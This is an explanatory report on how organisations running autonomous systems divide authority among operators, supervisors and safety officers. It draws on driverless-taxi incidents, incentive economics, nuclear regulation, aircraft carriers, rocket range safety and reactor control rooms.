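# Separating operator, supervisor and safety roles in high-risk autonomous systems

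## What do operators, supervisors and safety officers each do?

An autonomous system is a machine or software that carries out a task without a person controlling every step. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones, self-guiding rockets and AI models that work unattended on a computer, all of which can do serious harm when they go wrong. These systems still need people to send them out, watch them or answer their requests, repair them, and decide whether they should be running on a given day. The organisation has to settle who among these people can overrule whom, preferably before they disagree.

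The *operator* runs the system, or watches it and steps in when it goes wrong, either on site or over a data link. The *supervisor* is in charge of the operation, instructs the operators and is responsible for getting the work done, such as delivering parcels on time. The *safety officer*, who may be one person or a unit, judges whether the operation is safe and can challenge it, but is not responsible for its output.

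These terms have other meanings elsewhere, and "operator" varies the most. *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary of terms from laws and technical standards, lists uses in which the operator is a human, a company with a permit, or the driving software. Florida's traffic code, for example, treats the automated driving system as the operator while the system is running. In this report, "operator" always means a person, and "operating company" means the firm.

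### Seven powers in a fleet of 100 vehicles

Job titles say little about who can do what, so it is safer to define each role by its powers. An imaginary company, for example, runs 100 driverless delivery vans in one city. Ten operators in a control room each watch ten vans on a screen and can command any of them to brake. Two remote assistants answer the vans' requests for help but do not steer any van continuously. One shift supervisor runs the room. A safety officer works in another department and earns no bonus on deliveries, though whether that is enough independence is a separate question.

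| Power | What it means in this fleet | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Send the vans out at the beginning of a shift | Shift supervisor |
| Adjust | Change a route, postpone a delivery, answer a van's question | Operator; remote assistant for the questions |
| Intervene | Override one van that is about to do something dangerous | The operator watching that van |
| Stop | Halt one van or all 100 without asking first | Anyone in the control room, and the safety officer |
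| Approve changes | Let new software, a new map or a new district into service | Supervisor and safety officer together, on the engineers' proposal |
| Grant waivers | Let a van run although it fails a safety requirement, say with a dead camera | Safety officer, on the supervisor's written request |
| Restart | Put vans back on the road after a stop | Supervisor, once the safety officer agrees |

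Adjusting and intervening can look alike on a screen. An operator is adjusting when they send a van around a street market, because the software was driving acceptably and goes on driving. If they hit the brake because the van is rolling into the market, they are intervening. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in their framework for human oversight, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, that intervening requires both the understanding to recognise when to act and the control to do it. An operator with a working brake button but frozen video can stop the van but can't see when to.

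*Stop authority* is the recognised power to halt an operation without first getting permission from those who run it. In Austin, Texas, cars from the driverless-taxi company Waymo had repeatedly passed stopped school buses. The school district asked Waymo to stop running the cars during school-bus hours, but Waymo refused, as the vehicle-safety engineer Phil Koopman recounts in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. The district had no stop authority because it needed Waymo's agreement to halt the cars.

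It makes sense to let many people stop work but very few restart it, because a mistaken stop usually loses some hours of work, whereas a mistaken restart puts people back in front of the hazard. Under US federal regulations for offshore oil and gas (eCFR), anyone on a platform who sees an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm may stop work without fear of reprisal, and whoever receives the order must comply immediately. Only one designated person, who holds "ultimate work authority", may decide that the danger has passed and let work resume, and someone must record that decision in writing. The company must also make sure that everyone knows who holds this authority at all times, including when it changes hands.

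The imagined fleet has a stricter rule for resuming work than the offshore one. Offshore, the holder of ultimate work authority can resume work without anyone else's agreement. In the fleet, the supervisor has a hundred late vans to think about, so the safety officer must also agree, as the table shows.

Having a safety officer does not relieve the supervisor of responsibility for safety. According to FEMA, the federal emergency agency, the safety officer in the command system that US emergency services use for fires and disasters monitors the response, advises the incident commander, maintains the safety plan and stops unsafe acts. The commander and supervisors at every level remain ultimately responsible for safe conduct. The duties listed in FEMA's *Safety Officer* (2021) include investigating accidents and using emergency authority to stop unsafe actions "at any time". The safety officer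 can therefore support the commander while having less reason to rationalize continuing.

The waiver row is probably the most debatable in the table. A *waiver* is a formal decision to proceed although a safety requirement is not met. A safety officer who signs one has taken part in the decision to run, and so is somewhat less independent of it. But if the supervisor signs waivers instead, the person who wants the van on the road decides whether the dead camera matters.

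### Koopman's six roles, and who has to notice

People in the control room have similar titles but do quite different work. Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, sorts that work into six roles, each of which a person can fill on site or remotely. An operator performs at least one continuous control task, such as steering, from the driver's seat or from a desk with a steering wheel attached to a computer. A supervisor watches the automation and intervenes when necessary. A decision-maker answers specific questions from the machine, such as whether a traffic light is red or green, or whether it is safe to run over an object in the road. A responder deals with abnormal events, such as a stuck vehicle or a collision, and may have to improvise. A person on standby waits to take over another role and must stay alert enough to do so in time. A maintainer charges, cleans, calibrates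 and repairs the machine, and diagnoses its faults.

Koopman distinguishes supervisors from decision-makers by who has to notice the problem. A supervisor must notice it and step in, while a decision-maker relies on the machine to notice it and ask. A decision-maker may look away between questions and a supervisor may not, so this distinction determines how many vehicles one person can reasonably handle. Supervision fails when the person misses the hazard. Relying on a decision-maker adds another way to fail, because software that does not detect a problem never asks about it. If the machine asks what to do without offering a specific option to accept or reject, Koopman classes the person's work as response.

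Waymo's remote assistance agents played different roles in two incidents. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The software sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still extended. There was no crash, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The agent was a decision-maker in Koopman's sense. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB reports that a remote assistance agent in Novi called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, which is a responder's work.

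The companies say that remote assistants bear no responsibility for safety, which Koopman disputes. He argues that software sure enough to act would not have asked for help, so unless the request was pointless, the answer changes what the vehicle does and the person giving it owes reasonable care. Koopman (2026), a set of slides, describes the decision-maker's duty as casting a vote on how the system behaves. This fits the Austin case, where the car stood still until the answer came. The scheme is still one engineer's proposal, and *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* offers it as a starting point for a possible future standard from SAE, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation.

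Koopman uses "supervisor" to mean someone who watches a machine. Elsewhere in this report, a supervisor is the person in charge of the operation, and an operator is someone who watches a machine and steps in. The ten people at the screens in the imagined fleet are therefore supervisors in Koopman's terms but operators here, and the two remote assistants are Koopman's decision-makers.

### Splitting an act and judging an operation

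*Separation of duties*, a practice much older than autonomous systems, means splitting a task so that no single person can complete it alone. In bookkeeping, the employee who approves a payment does not also record it or hold the chequebook, so an employee would need an accomplice to steal. Many software firms likewise forbid programmers to release their own code until someone else has reviewed it. The *two-person rule* is a strict version that requires two authorised people to be present or act together for a critical act.

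The standard example is the launch procedure for Minuteman, an American nuclear missile. Two officers each had a launch key, and they had to turn their keys in unison. The switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both, according to the National Park Service's account of a Cold War launch site. A launch also needed a "vote" from another control centre or from an airborne command centre. Such rules are meant to keep anyone acting alone from taking a wrong or forbidden step with a nuclear weapon, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013).

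*Launching Missiles*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, describes a sequence in which the commander calls out codes to verify the launch message and the deputy repeats them. This protects against a forged order, a misread code or a rogue officer, but not against a genuine order that is bad or a flaw in the procedure that both officers have learned. The crew's job was to confirm and carry out the order, and neither officer was responsible for judging the whole operation.

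A safety officer checks whether the operation as a whole is safe. Suppose the delivery company adopted a two-person rule, requiring two operators to confirm before a van drives over an object in the road. This might catch some errors. The safety officer would ask whether ten vans are too many for one operator, whether the vans should be out in fog, and whether operators now confirm so many objects a day that they have stopped looking. Two operators with the same screens, training and supervisor could agree on every decision without raising any of these questions.

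A two-person rule makes it harder to act, because either person can block an act by not taking part, whereas stop authority makes it easier to halt, because any one person can do so. Confusing them would be dangerous, because if the emergency stop needed two keys, a van would keep rolling while the operator looked for a colleague. Even the U.S. Air Force instruction allows people to break the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens the safety of personnel or the security of a weapon.

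### What changes when the machine does the driving

In an ordinary van, the driver decides how much room to give a cyclist and when to give up on a blocked street. In a driverless van, engineers made most of those decisions months earlier, when they set the distances, chose when the software asks for help, and wrote the question it sends. In the Austin case, the agent made the visible mistake, but someone had already designed a system in which a single "No" from another state could make a stationary car drive past a school bus.

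*Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations* (McDermid and Parsons, 2023) explains that software and data largely govern how an autonomous system behaves, and that engineers can change both over the air. The data include configuration settings, maps with permitted routes and prohibited areas, and the examples from which a machine-learning component learned to recognise objects. An engineer can therefore change where the vans drive by editing a map, or how all 100 of them brake by altering one threshold, without being an operator, a supervisor or a safety officer. Real fleets can be larger. According to the NTSB, Waymo notified the US road-safety regulator in December 2025 of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles.

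The power to approve changes is routine in a fleet of ordinary vans, but in a driverless fleet it determines much of how the vans drive. McDermid and Parsons want written procedures for it that cover running old and new versions side by side and reversing an unwanted update. They also want people who work near the machine to be told about each change in its behaviour, since a worker who has learned how close a van will come may be wrong after an update.

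Oversight is also spread over time. Gaube and colleagues distinguish a task from its oversight, and argue that oversight usually needs at least three layers, each with different people. In their hospital examples, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient in real time. A system designer looks for a slow decline in accuracy over many patients and eventually retrains the model. A compliance officer, working from patient reports, can order the retraining. In the delivery fleet, an operator may catch one van cutting a corner, but only someone who reads the data from all 100 vans can see a habit that shows up once in every thousand corners.

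The machine may also be able to intervene. In an example from McDermid and Parsons, a remote operator mistakenly drives a vehicle towards an obstacle, and the vehicle overrides the command to avoid a collision. An operations centre and an on-site worker with a hand-held controller may also both be sending commands. The designer has to decide in advance whose command takes priority, and the operators have to know the order. Before anyone cleans or repairs the vehicle, someone must switch off the autonomous functions and check that they are off.

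Dividing the roles this way conflicts with the old assumption that one person is in charge in any situation and is by default responsible for whatever happens. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly observe in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System* that most armed forces and civil aviation work on this basis. They accept a single responsible operator as a pragmatic starting point for safety analysis, partly because law and politics favour it, but warn that it leads to "one operator, one site of blame". They also expect people under pressure to routinely step outside their defined roles. An operator in the delivery company who sees a van hit a cyclist will brake, call an ambulance and try to work out what the software was doing, whichever roles the table assigns those tasks to.

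## Why separate the roles at all?

Dividing authority adds expense and delay. The delivery company pays a safety officer who makes no deliveries, some decisions need two people, and after an accident more people can blame each other. The company could avoid these problems by having the shift supervisor make the safety decisions too. Most of the argument against combining the jobs comes from economists' work on incentives and from simple arithmetic about error, and it is stronger for some tasks than for others.

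### What a delivery bonus does to safety

Suppose the shift supervisor earns a bonus for every parcel that arrives on time and must also keep the vans safe. The company's board can count the parcels by midnight. Safety is much harder to measure, because a careless shift usually ends without a crash, just as a careful one does. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how such a bonus affects the part of a job that is hard to measure.

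Their model has an employer, whom economists call the *principal*, and a worker, the *agent*, who divides attention among several tasks, here deliveries (t₁) and safety (t₂). The employer pays a bonus at rate α₁ on measured deliveries and α₂ on measured safety. The work also places a burden on the worker, C(t₁ + t₂), which depends only on total attention and rises ever more steeply, so an extra hour on deliveries makes an hour on safety more burdensome. Under these assumptions, the worker attends to both tasks only if an hour on either earns the same bonus, which means α₁ = α₂. But the employer can't pay a bonus on safety if it can't be measured, so α₂ is zero, and any bonus on deliveries, however small, draws all the worker's attention to deliveries.

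The employer can restore the balance by setting α₁ to zero too. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so a worker on a fixed wage still does a fair amount and divides it between the tasks as the employer wishes, having no preference between them. They prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract pays only a fixed wage, even when the worker is indifferent to financial risk. They use this to explain why homeowners rarely offer a builder a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. With a bonus, the builder would save time by skimping on details that the homeowner cannot check.

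The all-or-nothing result is too extreme for a real control room. Most supervisors do not want a vehicle to hit a cyclist and would do some checking under almost any bonus. If the tasks only partly compete for attention, the best bonus in the model shrinks but need not fall to zero. Still, the harder it is to measure safety, the weaker the bonus on deliveries should be.

A weak bonus gives the supervisor little reason to hurry, and dividing the job avoids some of that problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an employer who divides many small tasks between two identical workers. If one is to put in more total effort than the other, the employer does best to give that worker all the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other worker the rest. The first worker can then have a strong bonus, because they have no hard-to-measure tasks to neglect. In the fleet, the supervisor would earn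 a bonus on deliveries, while a salaried safety officer would judge the fog, the new software and the number of vans per operator.

The model also supports limiting the safety officer's other duties. An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by removing the rewards for whatever competes with it, and Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should restrict side activities most tightly where performance is hard to measure. An employer can let a salesperson on commission make personal calls during working hours, because the commission still gives the salesperson a reason to sell. A safety officer on a fixed salary has no similar incentive to carry out inspections. If the officer also helps to dispatch vans on busy days, and colleagues are grateful for it, the inspections will probably suffer.

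Some tasks cannot be divided between roles, however. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that a factory worker on piece rates may always be able to work faster by taking less care. Similarly, an operator in the control room decides how long to study each screen before sending a van on. That decision affects both output and safety, and a safety officer cannot take it over. The bonuses of operators and supervisors therefore need to stay modest even after the company has appointed a safety officer. If the company doubles the delivery bonus after the appointment, it may end up less safe than it was before.

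Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from ordinary business. Electronics firms tend to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent representatives when each person's sales are hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees pay at most 10% of sales in royalties and keep the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profit. In 1989 a school caught a teacher in South Carolina giving students the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating. These cases make it quite believable that people shift their effort toward the results that are measured and rewarded. The claim that dividing the jobs also prevents accidents is an inference from these cases, since none of the employers was trying to prevent accidents.

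### When the checker gains by keeping quiet

A separate safety officer is of little use to the board if the officer's findings never reach it. Tirole modelled this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; published as a journal article in 1986). A principal owns the operation, an agent does the work, and a supervisor observes the agent and reports to the principal. Tirole's supervisor has no work of their own to get done, so the closest match in the fleet is the safety officer, and the shift supervisor is the agent. Calling Tirole's supervisor the "checker" avoids confusion with the shift supervisor.

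The agent knows how easy the job was, and the principal does not. When the job is easy, the agent can reach the target with little effort and keep the benefit. The checker sometimes finds proof of how easy or hard the job was. The checker cannot forge proof, but can hide it and claim there was nothing to find. If the proof would help the agent, for example by showing that a poor result was bad luck, the agent wants the principal to see it and nobody has a reason to hide it. The problem is that the checker may hide proof that would hurt the agent.

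If an agent gains more from keeping proof of its actions hidden than the principal pays the checker for producing that proof, a side payment between the two amounts leaves both the agent and the checker better off. If the principal pays at least as much as the agent would gain, the agent cannot outbid the principal. Suppose the safety officer discovers that the shift supervisor sent out six vans with dead cameras, and a report would cost the supervisor a $5,000 bonus. The officer earns the same salary either way, so almost any favour would make it worthwhile to stay quiet. The supervisor could offer money, a good word with the director, or silence about some lapse of the officer's.

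The board can respond by raising R or by lowering S. Lowering S means reducing the delivery bonus, which gives the supervisor less to protect and agrees with Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice. Raising R conflicts with that advice, because a reward for each violation reported is a bonus on a measured task. The officer would have good reason to spend the day looking for dead cameras, which are easy to count, and to ignore whether ten vans are too many for one operator. The smaller delivery bonus therefore looks like the safer remedy. Professional pride and fear of prosecution also discourage hiding things, but the inequality omits them.

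The agent may also pay the checker not to look. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add this possibility and a cost of checking to Tirole's model. They find that the principal can ignore such bribes if checking costs little and is likely to turn something up. Those conditions hold for a dead camera but not for a subtle flaw in new driving software, which might take weeks of tests to find. An officer who skips those tests also leaves no hidden proof for anyone to discover later.

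Tirole argues that coalitions inside an organisation can considerably reduce both the effort put into checking and the information that reaches the top. Separating the roles makes concealment harder, but does not remove this danger. A supervisor who inspects their own vans can hide a bad result alone, but if a separate officer inspects them, hiding it takes two people who trust each other.

### Which mistake the organisation would rather make

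Honest reviewers also make mistakes, either letting an unsafe operation run or halting a safe one. The political scientist Martin Landau argued that duplication in government, which looks wasteful, can make it more reliable. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extended Landau's work into a theory of both kinds of error and applied it to NASA. How often an organisation makes each mistake depends partly on how good its reviewers are and partly on how it combines their decisions.

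Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of unsafe operations and wrongly halts 5% of safe ones, and the two reviewers err independently. If either can veto, an unsafe operation passes only when both miss it, which happens 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. A safe operation passes only when both approve it, which happens 95% × 95% = 90.25% of the time, so the reviewers wrongly halt 9.75% of safe operations. If a halt requires both to object, they halt an unsafe operation only when both catch it, which happens 90% × 90% = 81% of the time, so 19% pass. They wrongly halt a safe operation 5% × 5% = 0.25% of the time. The last column of the table applies these rates to 1,000 operations, of which 20 are unsafe.

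| Arrangement | Unsafe operations that pass | Safe operations halted | In 1,000 operations, 20 of them unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 5% | 2 unsafe pass, 49 safe halted |
| Two reviewers, either can veto | 1% | 9.75% | 0.2 unsafe pass, about 96 safe halted |
| Two reviewers, both must object | 19% | 0.25% | 3.8 unsafe pass, about 2 safe halted |

When two reviewers must agree before halting an operation, they let through nearly twice as many unsafe operations as one reviewer alone. A company that appoints a safety officer but halts the vans only when the supervisor agrees will therefore have fewer interruptions but more unsafe operations than it would with a single reviewer.

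In the table, a second veto stops 1.8 more unsafe operations but also halts about 47 more safe ones, or roughly 26 needless halts for each additional unsafe operation caught. That is probably worthwhile if a needless halt means a late parcel and an unsafe operation has a fair chance of killing someone. If only one operation in every thousand is unsafe, the ratio rises to about 530 to one. At the table's rate of 20 per thousand, a third independent reviewer with a veto would cause about 246 needless halts for each further unsafe operation caught, so the benefit of adding reviewers shrinks quickly. It shrinks even faster if the reviewers tend to miss the same things.

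How much harm a false alarm does is partly a question of fact. A European Environment Agency review of cases in which people wrongly believed a risk to be real found that the costs were mainly economic, and called the fear of false positives "misplaced". But the measures against swine flu in 1976 led to some deaths and drew resources away from other health risks. In *The control of the use of beneficial but potentially dangerous technologies*, Heimann compares NASA with the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, focusing on new AIDS therapies. Patients dying of AIDS could lose their lives because of a cautious delay as well as a dangerous drug. A veto is easier to defend when it only keeps a van in its depot.

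### The agency that promoted and policed nuclear power

Heimann's book is about agencies whose political superiors tell them not to hold back a technology, and sometimes to promote it, while also insisting on no major accidents. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from it. The same commissioners oversaw both tasks. They could point to new reactors as signs of success but not to accidents that never happened, which put them in much the same position as the shift supervisor with the delivery bonus.

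By the early 1970s critics, including some of the US Atomic Energy Commission's own scientists, were accusing it of playing down doubts about whether emergency cooling systems would work. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. It gave licensing and safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and reactor development and the weapons programme to an Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

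It is hard to tell how much the split improved safety, because nobody can observe the same industry under the undivided commission. In March 1979, about four years after the new regulator began work, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The commission that President Carter appointed to investigate found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the regulator's practices. The regulatory staff had moved over from the old agency and evidently brought some of its habits with them. Separation can also make an agency too cautious, because officials who take the blame for accidents but get no credit for electricity have a reason to halt more than they should.

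### The case for leaving one person in charge

In an emergency, two people with equal authority can do harm. If a van catches fire in a road tunnel, someone has to decide at once whether the vans behind it should stop or back out, and a van that stops in the tunnel entrance blocks the fire engine. The supervisor and the safety officer might give opposite orders, or each might wait for the other. The delivery company can avoid this as fire services do, by giving the safety officer the power to stop a van but not to direct what happens next. The two can also have most of their disagreements before the shift starts.

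Divided authority may also blur responsibility. A supervisor who knows that the safety officer will check the brakes may check them less carefully, and the officer may assume that the supervisor has already checked. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives this objection some support. In it, the employer should never make two workers jointly responsible for one task, because each would bear some of the financial risk of the result and the employer would have to compensate both for it. But the model treats the two workers' efforts as interchangeable, and inspecting finished work is a different task from doing it. Companies can follow the principle by making the supervisor responsible for working brakes and the safety officer for a sound inspection, instead of making both responsible for "brake safety".

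Operators can brake without asking anyone, so separating the roles doesn't delay an emergency stop. For slower decisions, such as whether to release a software update, a day's delay usually does little harm. An update that fixes a dangerous fault is an exception and needs a quicker route.

The most impressive evidence for flexible authority comes from *high-reliability organisations*, which do complex and hazardous work with very few serious failures. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) describe flight operations on two US aircraft carriers under a total of four captains. A carrier is formally a steep hierarchy, but they found that during flight operations people worked almost as equals, and officers changed roles many times a day. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck had a duty to suspend flights at once if something was wrong, without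 asking a superior. Sailors were not punished for halting flights by mistake, and were often publicly congratulated when they were right. *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations*, a study of two nuclear-powered carriers, also reports that men at the lowest levels could make important decisions.

On these ships, checking is part of the work. Four engines control the cables that catch each landing plane, and the crew must set all four to suit its weight and speed. Two other stations repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening on the same communications net. By April 1987 one of the carriers, the *Enterprise*, had made 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error. Rochlin and colleagues credit the built-in redundancy and the crew's familiarity with one another's jobs.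 This is a strong argument against leaving safety to a specialist office, because the first person to see a hazard is usually someone doing the work.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, an economics paper by Aghion and Tirole, helps to explain why authority on the carriers shifts. It separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, which depends on who has the information. A safety officer may have the formal right to halt all 100 vans, but if only the control room sees the video, the control room largely decides whether the officer ever learns of a reason to halt them. Letting authority follow knowledge encourages initiative but reduces control from the top, which can harm safety. CAIB, the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, listed an informal chain of command outside NASA's rules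 among the practices that had damaged safety.

The carriers also had a weakness that sailors on deck could not correct. To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from one ship's training period, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. They managed it, but Rochlin and colleagues saw that the risks to people and equipment were higher. They describe the Navy as a "can-do" organisation, reluctant to say "we're not ready" until things have gone badly wrong. A sailor can halt a launch after spotting a loose tool on the deck, but a lack of training time isn't visible in the same way. An official who reviewed the schedule and had no stake in the exercise would be better placed to object.

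Flexible authority can also break down under a forceful commander. In 2001 the US submarine *Greeneville* surfaced beneath a Japanese fishery training ship, the *Ehime Maru*, and nine people on the ship died. According to APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, the sonar operator and a control technician had not questioned the captain's actions, although their job descriptions required them to. The newsletter describes the submarine as going from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours".

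The carriers' success also may not fully transfer. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original studies looked at parts of larger organisations, such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole. Carrier crews train constantly, partly because almost the entire crew changes about every forty months. Ten operators who learned their jobs in a few weeks and rarely see one another's screens would have the carriers' informality without much of the shared knowledge. The company already lets them halt the vans without asking, and it could well copy the carriers' practice of not punishing mistaken halts. It can follow both rules and still have a safety officer.

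Paperwork is perhaps the most familiar complaint about separate safety departments. A safety department delivers no parcels, so it has to show its work in other ways, and forms and briefings are easy to count. If the board judges the safety officer by completed checklists, it will get completed checklists, just as a parcel bonus gets it more deliveries. Every form also takes an operator's attention away from ten vans in motion. *Organizing for Reliability* retells an old army story in which nobody could tell an inspecting officer the purpose of one step in a gun drill. A veteran of the First World War eventually recognised it as left over from when a soldier had to hold the horses.

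The horses would probably have stayed in the drill with or without a separate army safety office, because procedures tend to remain after the reasons for them are gone if nobody has the job of removing them. The company could give the safety officer that job and check whether each form has ever kept a van in the depot. This is only a rough test, since a brake checklist may help by making someone look at the brakes.

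## How do rocket ranges, nuclear plants and armed forces divide authority?

The imagined delivery company can spend a day arguing about whether to release new software, but a rocket range has only seconds to act when a rocket turns towards a town. Ranges therefore decide what to do before launch and write the decision down. Nuclear plants and armed forces divide authority differently, partly because stopping does not always make them safe. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, and a warship that switches off its defences under attack may sink.

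### Destroying a rocket that the launch team wants to save

On a US launch range, a *range safety officer* watches each flight and can destroy the rocket without asking the launch team. The team may have spent years on the rocket and will usually want a few more seconds to see whether its guidance recovers. The officer, who is not responsible for getting the satellite into orbit, has much less reason to wait. The officer has this authority even when astronauts are on board. On the Apollo launches, the destruct system shut down the engines three seconds before destroying the rocket so that the capsule could get away.

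Long before launch, analysts calculate where debris would land if the rocket broke up at each moment of its flight. Allowing for wind and for the delay between a fault and a reaction, they draw *destruct lines* on the map, far enough from towns that debris should not reach them. During the flight, a computer keeps updating the *instantaneous impact point*, the spot where the rocket would come down if its thrust stopped at that moment. If that point is about to cross a destruct line, the officer sends a coded radio command. Explosives then cut open the propellant tanks, so that most of the fuel burns in the air instead of on the ground. The receiver, batteries and explosives are separate from the rest of the rocket so that a fault in the steering does not also disable them.

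A flight safety system can end a flight without destroying the vehicle. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, also licenses commercial launches, and its definition of such a system includes cutting the engines so that a vehicle can land.

Regulators set the acceptable risk well before the countdown. Under the eCFR's *Safety criteria*, a company may begin a flight only if every risk to the public is within set limits. For the public as a whole, the main limit is 0.0001 expected casualties per launch, or about one bystander killed or seriously injured in 10,000 identical launches. For any single bystander, the limit is one chance in a million.

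The officer still has to judge whether the tracking data on the screens is right, and occasionally whether destroying the rocket would make things worse. In January 2018 an Ariane 5 rocket left French Guiana on the wrong heading and flew close to the town of Kourou. By the time the safety team realised how near it was to land, destroying it could have dropped debris on the town, so they let it fly on. It released two satellites into the wrong orbit, and the satellites used much of their fuel correcting the error. If the team had followed a strict rule to destroy any rocket that left its corridor, people in Kourou might have been hurt.

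At Cape Canaveral, the officer who sends the command has traditionally belonged to the range's operations group and acted for its commander. At Vandenberg in California, the officer is part of the safety team. Both officers work for the government, not the company flying the rocket, which probably matters more than their place in the military organisation.

### What section 450.103 requires of a launch company

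The company also needs someone to challenge its decisions on the ground. In the FAA's launch rules, "the operator" means the licensed company. Section 450.103 of the eCFR, *System safety program*, requires the company to designate a mission director and a safety official for each launch or re-entry. The mission director is responsible for the safe conduct of all licensed activities and gives the final approval to proceed. The safety official may examine every aspect of the company's ground and flight safety operations, independently monitors whether the company is following its own procedures and its licence, and has direct access to the mission director.

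The mission director must ensure that all of the safety official's concerns "are addressed", which falls short of giving the official a veto. If the official worries about a valve, the mission director could ask an engineer for a calculation, accept it and launch, and could fairly claim to have addressed the concern even if the official still disagreed. The section also does not specify who sets the official's pay, or whom the official should turn to when the mission director is the problem. However, the company must describe its lines of communication and approval authority in its licence application, so the FAA can object to a weak arrangement before any launch.

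A 2006 version in the Code of Federal Regulations required both people to be employees of the launch company and the director to deal with concerns "prior to launch". The current section has neither requirement. The missing deadline may matter less than it seems to, since a concern about a launch is of little use afterwards, but the older wording was less open to dispute.

The current section sets firmer requirements for what happens after a flight. The company must compare the flight data with the assumptions in its safety analysis and resolve any inconsistency before the vehicle flies again. The mission director cannot drop this requirement merely because the next customer is waiting.

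Only the FAA can waive the public-risk limits, so a company that wants to launch cannot exempt itself. This does not physically prevent a launch, however. In December 2020 SpaceX asked for a waiver to exceed the risk limit in a test of SN8, a prototype of its Starship rocket. The FAA refused, and SpaceX launched anyway. The rocket crashed on landing and hurt nobody. The FAA then made the company investigate its decision-making and safety culture before it could resume tests that might endanger the public.

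### Writing the officer's decision into the rocket

Many rockets now carry an *autonomous flight termination system*, which does the officer's job on board. SpaceX first relied on one for a Falcon 9 launch from Florida in February 2017. Duplicate computers take the rocket's position and speed from satellite navigation and motion sensors, and repeatedly check them against rules loaded for that mission. A rule may be a boundary on the map, a limit on speed, or a gate that the rocket must pass through to continue. If the computers lose track of the rocket, they start a timer set to how soon it could reach a protected area, and end the flight when the timer runs out.

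Using computers saves ranges the cost of keeping transmitters and a crew ready for every launch. Computers also react faster than a person and do not hesitate, and a launch director cannot persuade them to wait.

The people who write and approve the rules file take over the judgement the officer used to exercise. They decide where the lines go, how long a rocket may fly without tracking data, and what to do when two sensors disagree. They also have to foresee cases like the Ariane launch, in which the right decision may be not to destroy the rocket. Unlike an officer with a few seconds to decide, they can take weeks over these questions and test their answers in simulation. But if they get something wrong, nobody watching the flight can correct it. In the delivery fleet's terms, much of the power to stop has moved into the power to approve changes.

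It therefore matters whether the people who check the rules are separate from those who planned the flight. A wrong number in the alignment of the Ariane's navigation units sent it off course. If one team supplies the planned heading to both the guidance and termination systems, the same mistake could enter both, and the onboard check would not detect it.

The approvers also have to check that the system can do what its rules require. When the first complete Starship lost control in April 2023, its termination system fired, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up, longer than the engineers expected. An officer pressing a button would have faced the same delay, because the button would have set off the same explosives.

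### Who is in charge of a reactor control room?

In a conventional US nuclear plant, a *reactor operator* works the controls. A *senior reactor operator*, who holds a more demanding licence, directs that work. The *shift supervisor*, who normally holds the same senior licence, is in charge of the plant for the shift. While the reactor is running, a licensed operator must be at the controls and a senior operator must be in the control room.

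Anyone at the controls of a nuclear reactor can shut it down if they believe it is unsafe, and an automatic protection system does so when certain measurements pass their limits. Restarting takes longer because staff must first work out why the reactor shut down. In an emergency, a senior operator on shift may approve a departure from the licence conditions if the public needs protection at once and no permitted action would provide it. The operator has this power because there may be no time to ask the regulator for a waiver.

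The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island exposed a weakness in this chain, because the crew had enough authority to stop a leak at any time but did not understand that there was one. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A panel light went out, but this showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close, not that it had closed. The operators saw a high water level on another instrument, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. The leak went on for more than two hours. By one account, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing a backup valve to stop it.

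After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to add a *shift technical advisor* to each shift. The advisor had a degree in engineering or science, or equivalent education, and training in how the plant behaves during accidents. The advisor assessed the state of the plant and advised the shift supervisor but did not take command or work the controls, and so could step back from the procedure and check whether the crew's explanation matched all the instrument readings.

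An advisor might know the theory well but have much less experience of running the plant than the crew. The commission's 1985 policy statement allowed one person with the required licence and engineering education to serve as both senior operator and technical advisor. The commission preferred this combined role, ideally held by the shift supervisor, but plants could keep a separate advisor.

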